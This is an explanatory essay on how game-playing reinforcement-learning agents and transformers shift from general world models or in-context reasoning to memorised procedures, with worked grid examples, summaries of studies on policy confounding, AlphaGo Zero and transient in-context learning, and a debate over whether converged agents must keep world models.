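# Memorised routes and general maps in game-playing agents: how the switch happens, how to detect it, and what it does to robustness

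## Playing from a map and playing from a memorised route

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent observes a game, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The state is the situation of the game at one moment, such as the positions of the pieces on a board or the agent's cell in a maze. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes or remembers. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole game. Later rewards usually count for less in that total, because they are multiplied by a discount factor slightly below one for each step of delay.

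An agent can learn a good policy in two ways. A model-based agent learns a model of the game, called a world model or map, which predicts the state each action leads to. It plans by searching through these predictions before it acts, and can use the same map for goals and routes it has never tried. A model-free agent learns its actions, or estimates of how good they are, directly from reward. After enough practice on one path through the game, it may end up with a memorised route, a procedure fitted to that path which picks each action without consulting a map. The two agents can earn identical scores while the game stays the same, but their scores diverge when someone moves the goal or blocks a corridor.

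### A grid of 25 cells

An agent plays on an open grid, five cells wide and five high, with each cell written as (column, row). It starts in the bottom left corner, (1,1), and the goal is in the top right, (5,5). It can move right, left, up or down, and a move into a wall or over the edge leaves it where it was. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The shortest routes take eight moves, four right and four up in any order, so there are 70 of them. In this example, training has settled on the one that runs along the bottom row to (5,1) and then up the right-hand column. At least three kinds of agent could produce this route.

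| Agent | What it stores | What it does for each move |
|---|---|---|
| Action list | Eight actions in order | Reads the next item, wherever it happens to be |
| Policy with one action per visited cell | Eight pairs of cell and action | Looks up its current cell |
| Map with search | 100 entries (25 cells, four actions each) giving the cell that follows, plus the place of the goal | Searches outward from its current cell, through at most 25 cells, until it reaches the goal |

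The list and the per-cell policy already differ in one respect. If the first move fails because the game drops an input, the list runs one step out of phase and the agent finishes at (4,5), one cell short. The per-cell policy looks up (1,1) again, repeats "right" and arrives after nine moves. But it has no entry at all for a cell such as (2,4), which the unchanged game allows and the usual route never visits. Acting well from such cells is out-of-trajectory generalisation, and the map with search manages it from anywhere. (The list happens to reach the goal from (2,4) too, in five actions, because the edges of an open grid stop the agent in the right places. One lucky success of this kind is poor evidence of a map.)

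Now a wall blocks (4,1), a cell on the route. The agent following the list reaches (3,1), bumps into the wall twice, then moves up four cells to (3,5), where the list ends. The agent with the per-cell policy reaches (3,1), looks up "right", bumps into the wall, and repeats this forever. The agent with the map bumps into the wall at most once, changes one entry in its map and searches again. From (3,1) it goes up, right, right, then up three times, so its whole route is still eight moves. The wall removes only five of the 70 shortest routes, so the altered game is hardly any harder than the original.

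If the wall is removed and the goal moves instead to (1,5), four moves straight up from the start, agents following the list or the per-cell policy still walk to (5,5) and collect nothing. Neither the list nor the policy stores the goal's location, so there is no location to update. The agent with the map has to change only the goal's location, and its search then returns the four moves. It must get the new location from the screen or another source; if nothing shows where the goal is, it has to explore to find it, as any other agent would.

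### What the fast procedure buys

An agent may still settle for a memorised route because it takes less memory and computation. The per-cell policy stores 8 entries against the map's 100, and each move takes one lookup. The difference hardly matters in so small a grid, but it grows quickly in larger ones. A planner that tried every sequence of eight moves would go through 65,536 of them. If it marked the cells it had already reached, it would need to examine only 25 cells, but a game with very many states has too many to track this way. Value iteration, another standard method, sweeps repeatedly over all states and re-estimates the value of each from the states that can follow it. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) gives the computation for one sweep as proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions, that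 is 2,500 steps for 25 cells and four million for 1,000.

A memorised route also avoids planning errors. If each entry in a map has a 98% chance of being right, an eight-step plan is right about 85% of the time and a fifty-step plan about 36%. A route that has worked a thousand times does not have this risk until the game changes.

How useful a faulty map is depends on how large its errors are. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that walks from home to food every day through barriers, some of which move overnight. It senses only the adjacent cells and tracks its position by counting its own steps, so its position errors accumulate. Agents that built maps from memory and planned on them needed up to 20 times fewer steps than agents that mixed random moves with moves towards the smell of food, and sometimes fewer still. The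 advantage grew with the size of the grid and the proportion of barriers, but it held only while barriers did not move too fast and position errors stayed small. Agents that always planned, with no other strategy to fall back on, could do drastically worse. The study is limited evidence about memorised routes, because the simpler agents followed a scent instead of a memorised route, and the comparison counted steps but not the computation that a memorised route saves.

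### Between the route and the map

Many agents store more information than one action per cell but less than a full map. Most commonly, they store action values, which estimate the discounted reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. The grid needs 100 of these numbers, and the agent picks the action with the highest value in its current cell. With a discount factor of 0.9, "right" is worth 0.478 at the start and 0.590 at (3,1), six moves from the goal. Q-learning learns such values without a map. After every move, it shifts the value of the action just taken part of the way towards the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

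How quickly the agent turns away from the wall depends on how widely it has explored. Suppose it learned almost only along its route, so "up" at (3,1) has a leftover value of 0.1. A bump gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same cell, so if each update moves a value halfway to its target, every bump lowers the value of "right" by 5%. The agent hits the wall 35 times before "up" has the higher value. If it had practised evenly over the whole grid, "up" would also start at 0.590, and a single bump would make the agent prefer it. With learning switched off, either agent may stay at the wall permanently.

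A moved goal is worse, because all 100 numbers summarise reward that is no longer there. In the simulations in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), model-free agents kept heading for the old reward location for many episodes after the reward moved, which made them much less likely to find the new one. According to Carvalho and colleagues, the underlying problem is that a local change in the game requires only a local change in a model, whereas a cached value depends on everything that comes after it, so corrections have to spread back to the values of earlier states.

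The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, splits the cached value in two. For every pair of states it stores how often the agent can expect to visit the second after leaving the first, with later visits discounted. A separate list holds the reward in each state. Writing $M(s,s')$ for the expected visits and $R(s')$ for the reward, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

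On the usual route, the entries for the start cell are 1 for (2,1), 0.9 for (3,1), and so on down to 0.478 for the goal. If the reward moves to (5,3), a cell on the route, the formula gives the correct new value, 0.590, without relearning $M$. For this reason, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends the method when an agent's reward keeps changing, as it does when the agent rewards itself for exploring. But if the reward moves to (1,5), the value is zero, because the agent never goes there. The stored visits depend on the policy the agent followed when it learned them. An agent that had wandered at random would have positive entries for every cell and could find its way to a reward in any of them.

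A wall is even harder for the agent to adjust to. The start cell's entries still predict visits to (4,1) and everything beyond it, and because the table doesn't store individual moves, the agent can't use it to work out that these predictions are wrong.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, tested both changes in simulated mazes. In the first test, a successor agent explored at random. They then placed it repeatedly on a newly rewarded cell, without letting it walk there, and returned it to the start, where its values immediately gave the shortest path. An agent with ordinary cached values had learned nothing about the route, even with one step of lookahead. In the second test, they trained the successor agent on a route, placed it beside a new barrier until it learned that the way was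 blocked, and returned it to the start. It still headed for the barrier, because only the entries for the cell next to the barrier had changed. A fully model-based agent took the detour. No parameter setting made a failing agent succeed.

Their next agent shows that an agent can have a correct map and still make choices tied to its old route. It stored single moves and recomputed its expected visits before each choice, but assumed that it would go on behaving as it had before. This was enough to get it round the barrier. It then learned to walk to one reward and was afterwards shown a larger one off its habitual paths. From its old starting point, it still went to the smaller reward.

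Despite these blind spots, the successor representation is quick to use, because each value takes one multiplication and sum, with no search. It needs more storage, with 625 entries for the grid. Russek and colleagues also found that the agent could correct its table between games by replaying stored moves and updating the table as if it had taken the best action each time. After 10,000 such updates the agent passed every test, but with too few it could adapt only to moved rewards. People show a similar but milder imbalance. In *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested volunteers on both kinds of change. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) reports that the volunteers adjusted significantly better to new rewards than to new connections between states, though they also adjusted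 to new connections to some extent.

### Three meanings of "shortcut"

"The agent learned a shortcut" can mean three things that have little to do with one another.

A change to the maze may open a shorter path, as when removing a wall puts the goal four moves away instead of eight. An agent with a map may still miss the shortcut, because its map still shows the wall and nothing along its usual route contradicts it. A standard exercise, which the course handout *Worksheet 9* (2019) reproduces, opens a shortcut in a maze after 3,000 steps. It compares a planning agent with one that also gets a bonus for exploring, which gives it a reason to check for changes.

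It may mean a misleading cue, or shortcut feature, which predicts the right action in training but is not the reason the action is right. If a red tile lies next to the goal in every training game, the agent can learn to head for red tiles. An agent's own regular behaviour can create such false correlations, an effect called policy confounding.

"Shortcut" may also mean a faster procedure, as when a lookup replaces a search. The memorised route in the grid is a shortcut only in this sense, because it is exactly as long as the route a planner would find and involves no red tile. An agent that follows it is also likely to miss a shorter path when one opens.

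### Four agents with the same score

If an agent uses a fast procedure to cross the grid in eight moves, game after game, its map could be in any of four conditions.

- The agent never learned a map. It hit on the bottom-row route early and stayed out of the 16 cells that lie off it.
- The agent keeps a map but does not use it. Early exploration filled in all 100 entries and they are still there, but the per-cell policy now picks every move.
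- Training overwrote the map. The agent once had those entries, in the same network that produces its actions, and practice on the route changed the connections that stored them.
- The map works alongside the fast procedure. The agent uses the lookup while all goes as expected and searches when something does not.

The foraging agent of Madani and colleagues uses the last arrangement. One strategy at a time picks the move while the others keep receiving every action and observation, so a map can stay up to date while a simpler strategy chooses the moves. Russek and colleagues describe a long-standing proposal that the brain also runs a model-based and a model-free system in parallel, and that the two compete to control behaviour.

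On the original grid, all four agents take the same action in each of the same eight cells, and each collects a reward of 1. Since a score depends only on the moves an agent makes, more games on this grid would not distinguish them. When (4,1) is blocked, only the agent with a working map alongside its fast procedure gets past. The other three stop at the wall and look alike, although they need different repairs. The agent without a map has to explore cells it has never entered. The agent with an intact but unused map only needs to start using it again to choose actions. The agent whose map was overwritten by training has to relearn it, unless its developers saved an earlier copy.

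## How training can replace the map with a fixed procedure

An agent can stop using information it needs even though the game never changes and the agent's score never drops. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) attributes this to policy confounding, in which an agent's own routine creates false correlations, and uses a small maze as its main example.

### A signal that stops mattering

In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or a purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of that colour at the far end. The matching goal gives a reward of +1 and the other goal gives −1. Each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward, so the agent does best by taking a shortest path to the matching goal. The agent sees its own location at every step but the signal only in the starting cell. Its input includes the last ten observations, so the signal stays in the input throughout a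 direct walk.

While the agent still moves at random, it has to remember the signal throughout the game, because it may be anywhere in the maze whichever colour it saw. Training then settles on two paths, along the top of the maze after green and along the bottom after purple, so the agent reaches the upper cells only in green games. It now earns the same reward by following the rule "from an upper cell, go to the green goal" as by following "go to the goal that matches the signal", and the first rule needs only the current location. This works because the two paths share no cell after the start. Other shortest paths overlap, and an agent that settled on those would still have to remember the colour.

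For the test, Suau and colleagues put ice in the middle of the maze. An agent crossing it along the top slips to the bottom, and one crossing along the bottom slips to the top. After a green signal, the agent therefore ends up in a lower cell, where it has only ever been in purple games. It walks to the purple goal and loses a point. Correcting the slip would have been worthwhile, since the right goal is worth 2 points more than the wrong one, which equals the penalty for 20 steps. An agent could have taken the same path in the original maze by moving down twice at that spot, so this is a failure of out-of-trajectory generalisation.

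This failure differs from that of the per-cell policy in the 25-cell grid, which had no entry for cells off its route. Here the agent has visited the lower cells many times and has a well-practised action for each. Only the combination of a lower cell and a green signal is new, and the agent now ignores the signal.

### What the policy hides

Suau and colleagues describe a state by a set of variables, which in the T-Maze are the past and present locations, signals and actions. A state representation, written $\Phi$, keeps some of these variables and drops the rest, so several states can have the same representation. It is a Markov representation if it predicts rewards and what comes next as well as the full state does, for every state and action in the game:

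$$R(s,a)=R(x,a),\qquad P(x'\mid s,a)=P(x'\mid x,a)$$

Here $x=\Phi(s)$ is the representation of the current state $s$, $R$ is the reward for taking action $a$, and $P$ is the probability that the next state has the representation $x'$. The smallest Markov representation of the T-Maze contains the initial signal and the current location.

A policy-Markov representation, or $\pi$-Markov for a policy $\pi$, only has to meet these conditions in the states the policy visits and for the actions it takes there. Once the agent keeps to its two paths, location alone meets the conditions from the first step onwards. If the policy never leaves the starting cell, the agent needs no variables, because nothing it experiences varies.

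To separate a correlation that the policy creates from a real property of the game, the theory borrows the do-operator from the study of causation. Writing $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means setting the representation to $x$ by intervention, as opposed to observing that it happens to be $x$. A policy confounds a representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(x,a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(x),a)$$

or if the same kind of difference appears in the probabilities of the next representation. The left side covers only states that the agent reaches by its own policy. The right side covers every state with that representation, visited or not. When a trained agent arrives at the green goal by itself, the reward is always +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If an experimenter places it there, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

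By Theorem 1 of the paper, the policy confounds any $\pi$-Markov representation that saves memory by using only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation. The proof is by contradiction. Without confounding, the smaller representation would predict correctly in all the states that share it, including those the policy never visits, so it would be Markov. But by definition, a minimal Markov representation stops being Markov if any variable is removed, so the smaller one must make a wrong prediction somewhere in the game. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a representation, which has to be tested in experiments.

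A policy can also make an otherwise irrelevant variable useful, such as the number of steps taken so far. If the start is fixed and the result of every move is certain, the agent can infer its position from the step count and choose every action using that count alone. It then behaves like the action list in the 25-cell grid.

### The rise and fall in the altered maze

Suau and colleagues trained agents with two standard methods, PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and DQN (deep Q-network). PPO is on-policy, meaning that it updates the policy using only games played with the current version. DQN is off-policy and learns action values from a replay buffer, which stores past experience, including games played under older policies. They tested the agents repeatedly during training, in the original maze and in the icy one, and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

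PPO's return in the icy maze first rose along with its return in the original maze, then fell as the agents settled on their preferred paths. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences still played optimally in both mazes long after it had settled on a policy. When the buffer held only the last 10,000 experiences, DQN's return on the ice also fell, because the buffer soon held little but near-identical games. PPO's decline is therefore more likely to come from narrow training data than from some other difference between PPO and DQN.

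The same pattern appeared in two other small grids. In Key2Door, the agent must fetch a key at one end of a corridor and carry it to a door at the other. In training it always starts at the key's end, so being near the door comes to imply having the key. Agents did poorly when the test started them near the door without the key. In Diversion, the observation gives the agent's column and row, but the best path stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row until a diversion sends it to the bottom. The agent needs no memory in this task, because the row it ignores is in its current observation.

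Suau and colleagues also measured how much the PPO agent's action probabilities changed when they switched the remembered signal in its input from green to purple and left everything else the same. They did this in each cell of the T-Maze. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right cell, near the end of the walk. That effect was weaker by 30,000 steps and gone by 100,000, while the effect in the starting cell had kept growing. By then, the network no longer responded to the signal after the first move, even though the signal was still in its input.

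This rules out the simplest of the four conditions a map can be in, that the agent never learned what it needed, because the colour signal did affect its choices near the goals partway through training. The test measures only the network's output, so it can't show whether the signal was overwritten or remains in the inner layers unused. Neither PPO nor DQN plans with a model of the maze, so the agent lost a general rule for choosing between goals rather than a full map. A narrower rule with the same score replaced it.

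*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025), a follow-up paper by the same lead author, uses individual updates to explain why training can remove a rule that does no harm. When the policy has become regular, all the examples of a given location in a training batch may come with the same signal. The update then strengthens an action for that location regardless of the signal, the agent takes the action more often, and the next batch is even more uniform. In the limit, the state-action pairs that would correct the mistake become so rare that the agent would need an infeasible number of games to meet enough of them. Suau argues that the strength of this effect depends on how the algorithm weights each example, so developers can reduce it by changing the weighting, as well as through the broader exploration and added noise that the earlier paper tried.

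All of this evidence comes from toy grids with a few cells, and Suau and colleagues leave open how much policy confounding affects agents in realistic games. The theory predicts that the risk is greatest when a neural network determines which variables are kept, the agent learns only from its latest games, and those games have become nearly identical. A table with a separate entry for every state avoids the problem because it never merges states.

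### Training a network to imitate search

Policy confounding is a side effect of training, but other methods deliberately produce a fast procedure by training a network to imitate the results of planning. The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that learned only by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how it works.

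The network takes in a board position and its recent history, and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations over 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows the tree down from the current position, choosing moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the average evaluation of each move that led there. After the last simulation, the program turns the number of visits to each move into a probability of playing it.

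These search probabilities are usually much better than the network's own first guess, so they can serve as its training target. If $p_a$ is the network's probability for move $a$ and $q_a$ the probability that search gave it, $v$ the network's estimate of the result and $z$ the actual result, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a q_a\log p_a+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term corrects the estimate of who will win. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those of the search. The last term penalises large weights $\theta$ (the network's adjustable connection strengths), and $c$ sets how strongly. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce still better targets. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to two more games under the name AlphaZero. In chess,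 AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, because its network directed the search to the most promising lines.

Playing the trained network without search shows how much of the planning it has learned. Silver and colleagues rated several programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, always playing its most probable move, reached 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the earlier program that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. Going by the ratings, the network alone would win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan.

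With search, AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of 5,185. If the Elo scale holds across so wide a gap, the network alone would win fewer than one game in 100,000 against the full program. Training had therefore turned much of the search into a single pass through a network, but most of the program's advantage over its predecessors still came from search.

The open-source program KataGo shows a similar gap. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), one version of its network plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, at about 2,738 on a rating list of human players. Eight playouts (simulated continuations) per move add about 325 points, and each doubling from there to 512 adds roughly 240 more, for a total gain of about 1,762. With more than 128 playouts, it is superhuman. These estimates assume that ratings from games between KataGo networks carry over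 to games against people. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) reports tournaments in which networks without search played copies of themselves that used one of four search methods, with 800 iterations per move. Every search method beat the network alone by a significant margin.

AlphaGo Zero's training suggests that ladders are hard to compress in this way. Ladders are forced capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. They are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training. A plausible reason is that a player works out a ladder by following it to the end, and one distant stone can reverse the outcome, so the position around the first move is a poor guide to it.

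In this kind of program, training can't overwrite the map, because the map is the rules of Go, which the programmers supplied. The search uses the map together with the fast procedure at every move. If someone deploys the network alone to save computing time, the program no longer uses the map, although it still plays very well. A network of this kind is far more general than a route through one maze, because it has to choose moves in positions it has never encountered. But without search, the program doesn't check the consequences of a move before choosing it, unless the network has learned to do something like that internally. Playing strength alone isn't enough to tell whether it has.

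### From reading the answer to remembering it

A general method can also fade during ordinary training, even when there is no search to imitate and no policy narrows the data. The clearest experiments use transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer can take an answer from its context, the sequence it is processing. This is called in-context learning, and it works even when the pairings in that sequence are new. A transformer can also recall an answer from its weights, which is called in-weights learning and works only for pairings that appeared in training unchanged.

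In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues designed a task that a network could solve in two ways. Each sequence showed eight labelled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth for the network to label. Three of the eight images were of the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise the labels.

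Singh and colleagues tested which method a network was using by giving it two kinds of sequence. In one, they randomly relabelled two familiar characters as 0 and 1. Memory was useless there, so the network could be right more than half the time only by using the context. The other kind left out the matching images, so that only memory could help.

Accuracy on the relabelled sequences rose, peaked, and then fell until the ability had disappeared. Memory improved slowly over the same period, and the training loss (the error that training minimises) kept falling, so the loss alone gave no sign of the decline. An earlier study of the same setting stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak, and found no decline. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

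In-context learning declined even though copying from the context already solved every training sequence. Singh and colleagues suggest that this happens because a transformer never matches two images perfectly, which leaves a small error that memorised labels can remove. They also found signs that copying and memorisation compete for space in the network. Wider networks, which can carry more information between layers, kept more of their in-context ability for longer, but deeper networks did not. Having more characters to memorise slowed the decline, as did making some characters much more common than others, although an extreme imbalance stopped in-context learning from appearing at all.

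The most reliable way to prevent the decline in in-context accuracy was L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. At moderate strengths, in-context accuracy lasted to the end of the runs, while the memorised answers faded. This suggests that reading from context needs smaller weights than storing thousands of labels. When the penalty was too strong, the decline returned. Even the best setting left networks with little or no memory for labels. The researchers found no way to keep both methods except to stop training at the right time.

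### What survives the change

In a later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline in a two-layer network, which they could examine piece by piece. Each sequence had two labelled images and a third to label, and they used four tests to distinguish between the methods the network might be using.

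| Test | What the context contains | What a good score requires |
|---|---|---|
| In-context | A matching image, with new labels 0 and 1 | Reading the pairing from the context |
| In-weights | Neither a matching image nor the correct label | Memory alone |
| Constrained | The correct label, but next to the wrong image | Memory, which the network may use to choose between the two labels shown |
| Flip | Both characters, with their labels swapped | Following the context; a network that follows memory scores zero |

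The trained network scored close to chance on the in-weights test and almost perfectly on the constrained one. It had learned a hybrid procedure that used remembered pairings to choose between the two labels in its context. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, this hybrid coexisted with true in-context learning, and the flip test showed the balance shifting from one to the other. So one procedure can replace another gradually.

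The researchers then swapped parts of the network between different points in training. Putting the second layer from the end of training into earlier versions hardly affected their behaviour, except in versions from the very beginning. The second layer's function had therefore barely changed during the switch. The change was in the first layer, whose components had been linking each label to the image before it, as copying from the context requires, and then came to attend to each item by itself.

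The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appeared even though training later abandoned it. Networks struggled to learn from data that only in-context learning could solve, but they learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave them the finished second layer from the earlier run. As the hybrid slowly developed, training had been building a layer that in-context learning could use first. The title's term "coopetition" refers to how the two methods compete for the first layer and cooperate through the second.

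Training rewrote one half of the mechanism and kept the other half in a new role, so neither "overwritten" nor "kept but unused" quite describes the result. An ability that has vanished from an agent's behaviour may therefore take less training to relearn than it took to learn, if the new data require it. More of the same data may not help. Networks that had fully learned the hybrid from data suited to it did not develop in-context learning when they were then trained on sequences that either method could solve.

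In the 2025 study, the researchers also prevented the decline by making the matching image in the context identical to the image the network had to label. In the usual data, it was a different drawing of the same character. The change made matching easy, so memory no longer had an advantage and in-context learning persisted. It also worked in the larger networks of the 2023 experiments, although in-context learning fades so slowly there that even the unmodified runs did not lose it completely.

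These networks label images and take no actions, so they are only an analogy for a game-playing agent that could either read a maze from the screen or remember the way. It is also uncertain how far the results apply to full-sized language models. Singh and colleagues saw the same decline with inputs derived from the vocabulary of the LLaMA language models, but did not train a language model. Chan, Chen and colleagues analysed a simplified model in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024), in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the context and one that uses memory. They identified properties of the training data that make in-context learning appear and later disappear, then produced similar behaviour in a large language model by fine-tuning it (training it further) on selected prompts.

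### When it pays not to learn

An agent may also end up with a fixed procedure because a more flexible one would not have earned more reward. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020) analyses when this happens to agents trained on many related tasks. Training adjusts the agent's weights over thousands of tasks, but the weights stay fixed within each task. During a task, the agent can adapt only through the changing activity of a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. Training can produce an agent that uses this activity to learn about its current task, or one that does the same thing in every task.

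Their simplest task offers two levers for a lifetime of $T$ pulls. One always pays 0. The other pays an average of $\mu$, which stays the same for a lifetime but varies between lifetimes around a mean of −1, with standard deviation $\sigma_p$. Individual payments also vary around $\mu$, with standard deviation $\sigma_l$. An agent that tries the uncertain lever $n$ times and then sticks with whichever lever looks better should choose the $n$ that maximises

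$$-n+\mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\,p(\hat\mu>0)\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is its estimate of $\mu$ after those trials. Each trial costs 1 on average. The other term is what the agent expects to earn over the rest of its life by staying with the uncertain lever whenever the estimate is positive.

If payments are noise-free ($\sigma_l=0$), one pull of the uncertain lever reveals $\mu$ exactly. With $\sigma_p=1$, that lever is the better one in 16% of lifetimes, and knowing whether it is adds an average of 0.083 to each remaining pull. Trying it raises the expected total payment only if the lifetime is at least 14 pulls. This threshold drops to four pulls with $\sigma_p=2$ and rises to 237 with $\sigma_p=0.5$. Noisy payments raise the thresholds, because the agent needs more pulls to learn as much.

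An agent may do better not to learn which task it is in, either because the tasks are so alike that one choice is nearly always right or because they differ in ways that matter but take too long to discover. In the second case, a fixed choice is the best policy even though the agent would gain a lot from knowing the task.

Trained networks followed this theory closely. When conditions favoured learning, they tried the uncertain lever and then settled on the better one. Otherwise, they always chose the safe lever, even in lifetimes when it was the worse choice. The boundary between the two behaviours was sharp, and it moved as the theory predicted when lifetimes grew longer. Lange and Sprekeler also trained 1,000 networks with different random starting weights close to the boundary, where learning was slightly better. The networks split into one group that explored and another that never touched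 the uncertain lever. The same training program can therefore produce either kind of agent, depending on the starting weights.

The same trade-off appeared in a six-by-six grid with three hidden rewards. The smallest was always in the same place. The medium one could be in any of five cells and the largest in any of 11, and neither moved during a lifetime. After each reward the agent went back to the start. Agents trained with short lifetimes walked straight to the small reward repeatedly. Those trained with longer lifetimes looked for the medium reward, and those with the longest searched for the large one and then kept returning to it. All the agents did worse when tested with a different lifetime from the one used in training. Agents trained on short lifetimes, for example, made poor use of 100 steps. They had never learned to search for the larger rewards, because in training they had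 no time to use what they would have found.

The long-lived agents behaved much more as if they had a map. After finding the large reward by a roundabout search, they returned to it by a shorter path. When too few steps remained to reach it again, they switched to the small reward nearby. Lange and Sprekeler infer from this behaviour that the agents had learned how the relevant parts of the grid connect. But unless performing this well requires a map, the agents could also have learned good responses without one over a million training games on grids of the same shape.

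## Whether a skilled agent must keep a model of its world

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, argues that an agent can play perfectly with almost no map. He and Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, were discussing networks that play the board game Othello. A network trained to win had seemed to track the board less well than one trained only to make legal moves. Branwen thinks an agent that learns from reward models its world only as far as this increases its reward. The agent may need a rich map while it is still improving at a complicated game. Once it has fully converged, meaning that no further training could improve its policy, its map may be arbitrarily poor.

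### The win button and the endgame table

Branwen imagines a version of Othello in which the player may press a button labelled "win" on the first move. The best policy is to press it, so a fully converged agent learns that one action and nothing about the rest of the game. Another participant had suggested giving the agent a map first, by training a network on legal moves until it could represent the board, then freezing those weights and training extra layers to win. Freezing the weights stops training from overwriting the map, but Branwen replied that the agent would still ignore whatever did not affect reward, just as an agent that receives the exact board as input can ignore most of it.

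His real-life example is the endgame table, a database that gives perfect play for every chess position with only a few pieces left. Programmers need the rules of chess to compute the table, but the finished table holds only answers, with no model of the game and none of the concepts that human players use. Unlike a memorised route, it covers every position within its range, including unusual ones. But its answers are computed for one goal and one set of rules. If a rule change made stalemate a win, some of them would be wrong, and nothing in the table could be used to correct them.

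Branwen expects a similar loss when developers distil a large model, which means training a smaller or faster one to imitate it. He predicts that a model distilled to control a robot quickly and with little compute would lose much more of the knowledge its task doesn't require than the original model would. Anyone trying to check the robot's safety by examining the distilled model's internal map might then find the relevant parts missing. He offered no experiment to support this prediction.

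### Models that give the same values

Branwen describes fully converged agents as value-equivalent. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this idea for models that may differ in content but are interchangeable for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which re-estimates the value of a state from the reward for the next move and the value of the state that follows. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to every state, the update is

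$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v(s')\big],$$

where $a$ is the action that $\pi$ picks in state $s$, $r$ the reward, $s'$ the next state and $\gamma$ the discount factor. A model is value-equivalent to the real game, for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions, if it produces the same updates as the real game for all of them in every state.

Suppose the only policy in the set takes a shortest route to (5,5) from every cell of the 25-cell grid, and the only function is that policy's own values. Each cell's value then depends only on its distance from the goal. A model in which "right" leads from (1,1) to (1,2) instead of (2,1) is wrong, but it still gives (1,1) the correct value, because both neighbouring cells are seven moves from the goal. A model could even reduce the grid to a line of nine distances, from zero to eight, without any error in value.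 But if the goal moved to (1,5), that model couldn't show that (1,2) is now nearer than (2,1).

Adding policies and functions rules out more models. A policy that reaches the goal from (2,1) but bumps into the edge forever at (1,2) gives the two cells different values, which exposes the error. Grimm and colleagues proved that only the true model remains once the sets include all policies and all functions, but much smaller sets can be enough. On the grid, four policies (always right, always left, always up and always down) and 25 functions, each equal to 1 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, would be enough. The update with one of these functions gives the probability that a move ends in that cell, so the updates with all 25 give the whole map.

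An agent with a single reward to pursue has no use for most of those functions. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require a model to match only the long-run values of policies under the game's actual reward. Even when this requirement covers every policy, many models can meet it, and planning perfectly with any of them gives an optimal policy for the real game. These models can be wrong about anything that never affects reward, such as the background of an image. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, a planning program that learns its own model, is in effect trained towards a model of this kind. A change to MuZero based on their theory brought a small but significant improvement on Atari video games. *Deciding What to Model* (2022) uses an approximate version of value equivalence because an agent may do better if it doesn't try to model every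 detail.

These results support Branwen's claim that an optimal agent can be ignorant of much of its game, but they don't extend to the game with the win button. Value equivalence requires correct values in every state, including states the agent never visits, so a value-equivalent model of the button game would still have to value ordinary Othello positions correctly. Branwen's argument also needs the premise that an agent has no reason to model situations that never arise under its policy. Better support for this premise comes from research on policy confounding, in which Suau and colleagues saw agents in small mazes lose a rule that mattered only off their usual paths.

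### What training actually finds

Turner doubted that results about full convergence apply to the systems people build. Developers stop training large language models well before convergence, because training further would be a poor use of computing power. Branwen had called early stopping a gimmick, but Turner considered it the relevant baseline.

Turner also pointed out that different settings of a network's weights can produce the same optimal policy, some by using a world model and others by using heuristics, so a proof that training reaches an optimal policy doesn't show which kind of network it produces. He thought this depends on which internal circuits training tends to build from a given starting network, and he doubted that convergence results could settle it. He also suspected that Branwen was using "agent" for both the learning process and the network it produces. Branwen had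 called knowledge of irrelevant squares a wasteful bug, but only the learning process changes the weights, so the argument has to show that this process removes such knowledge.

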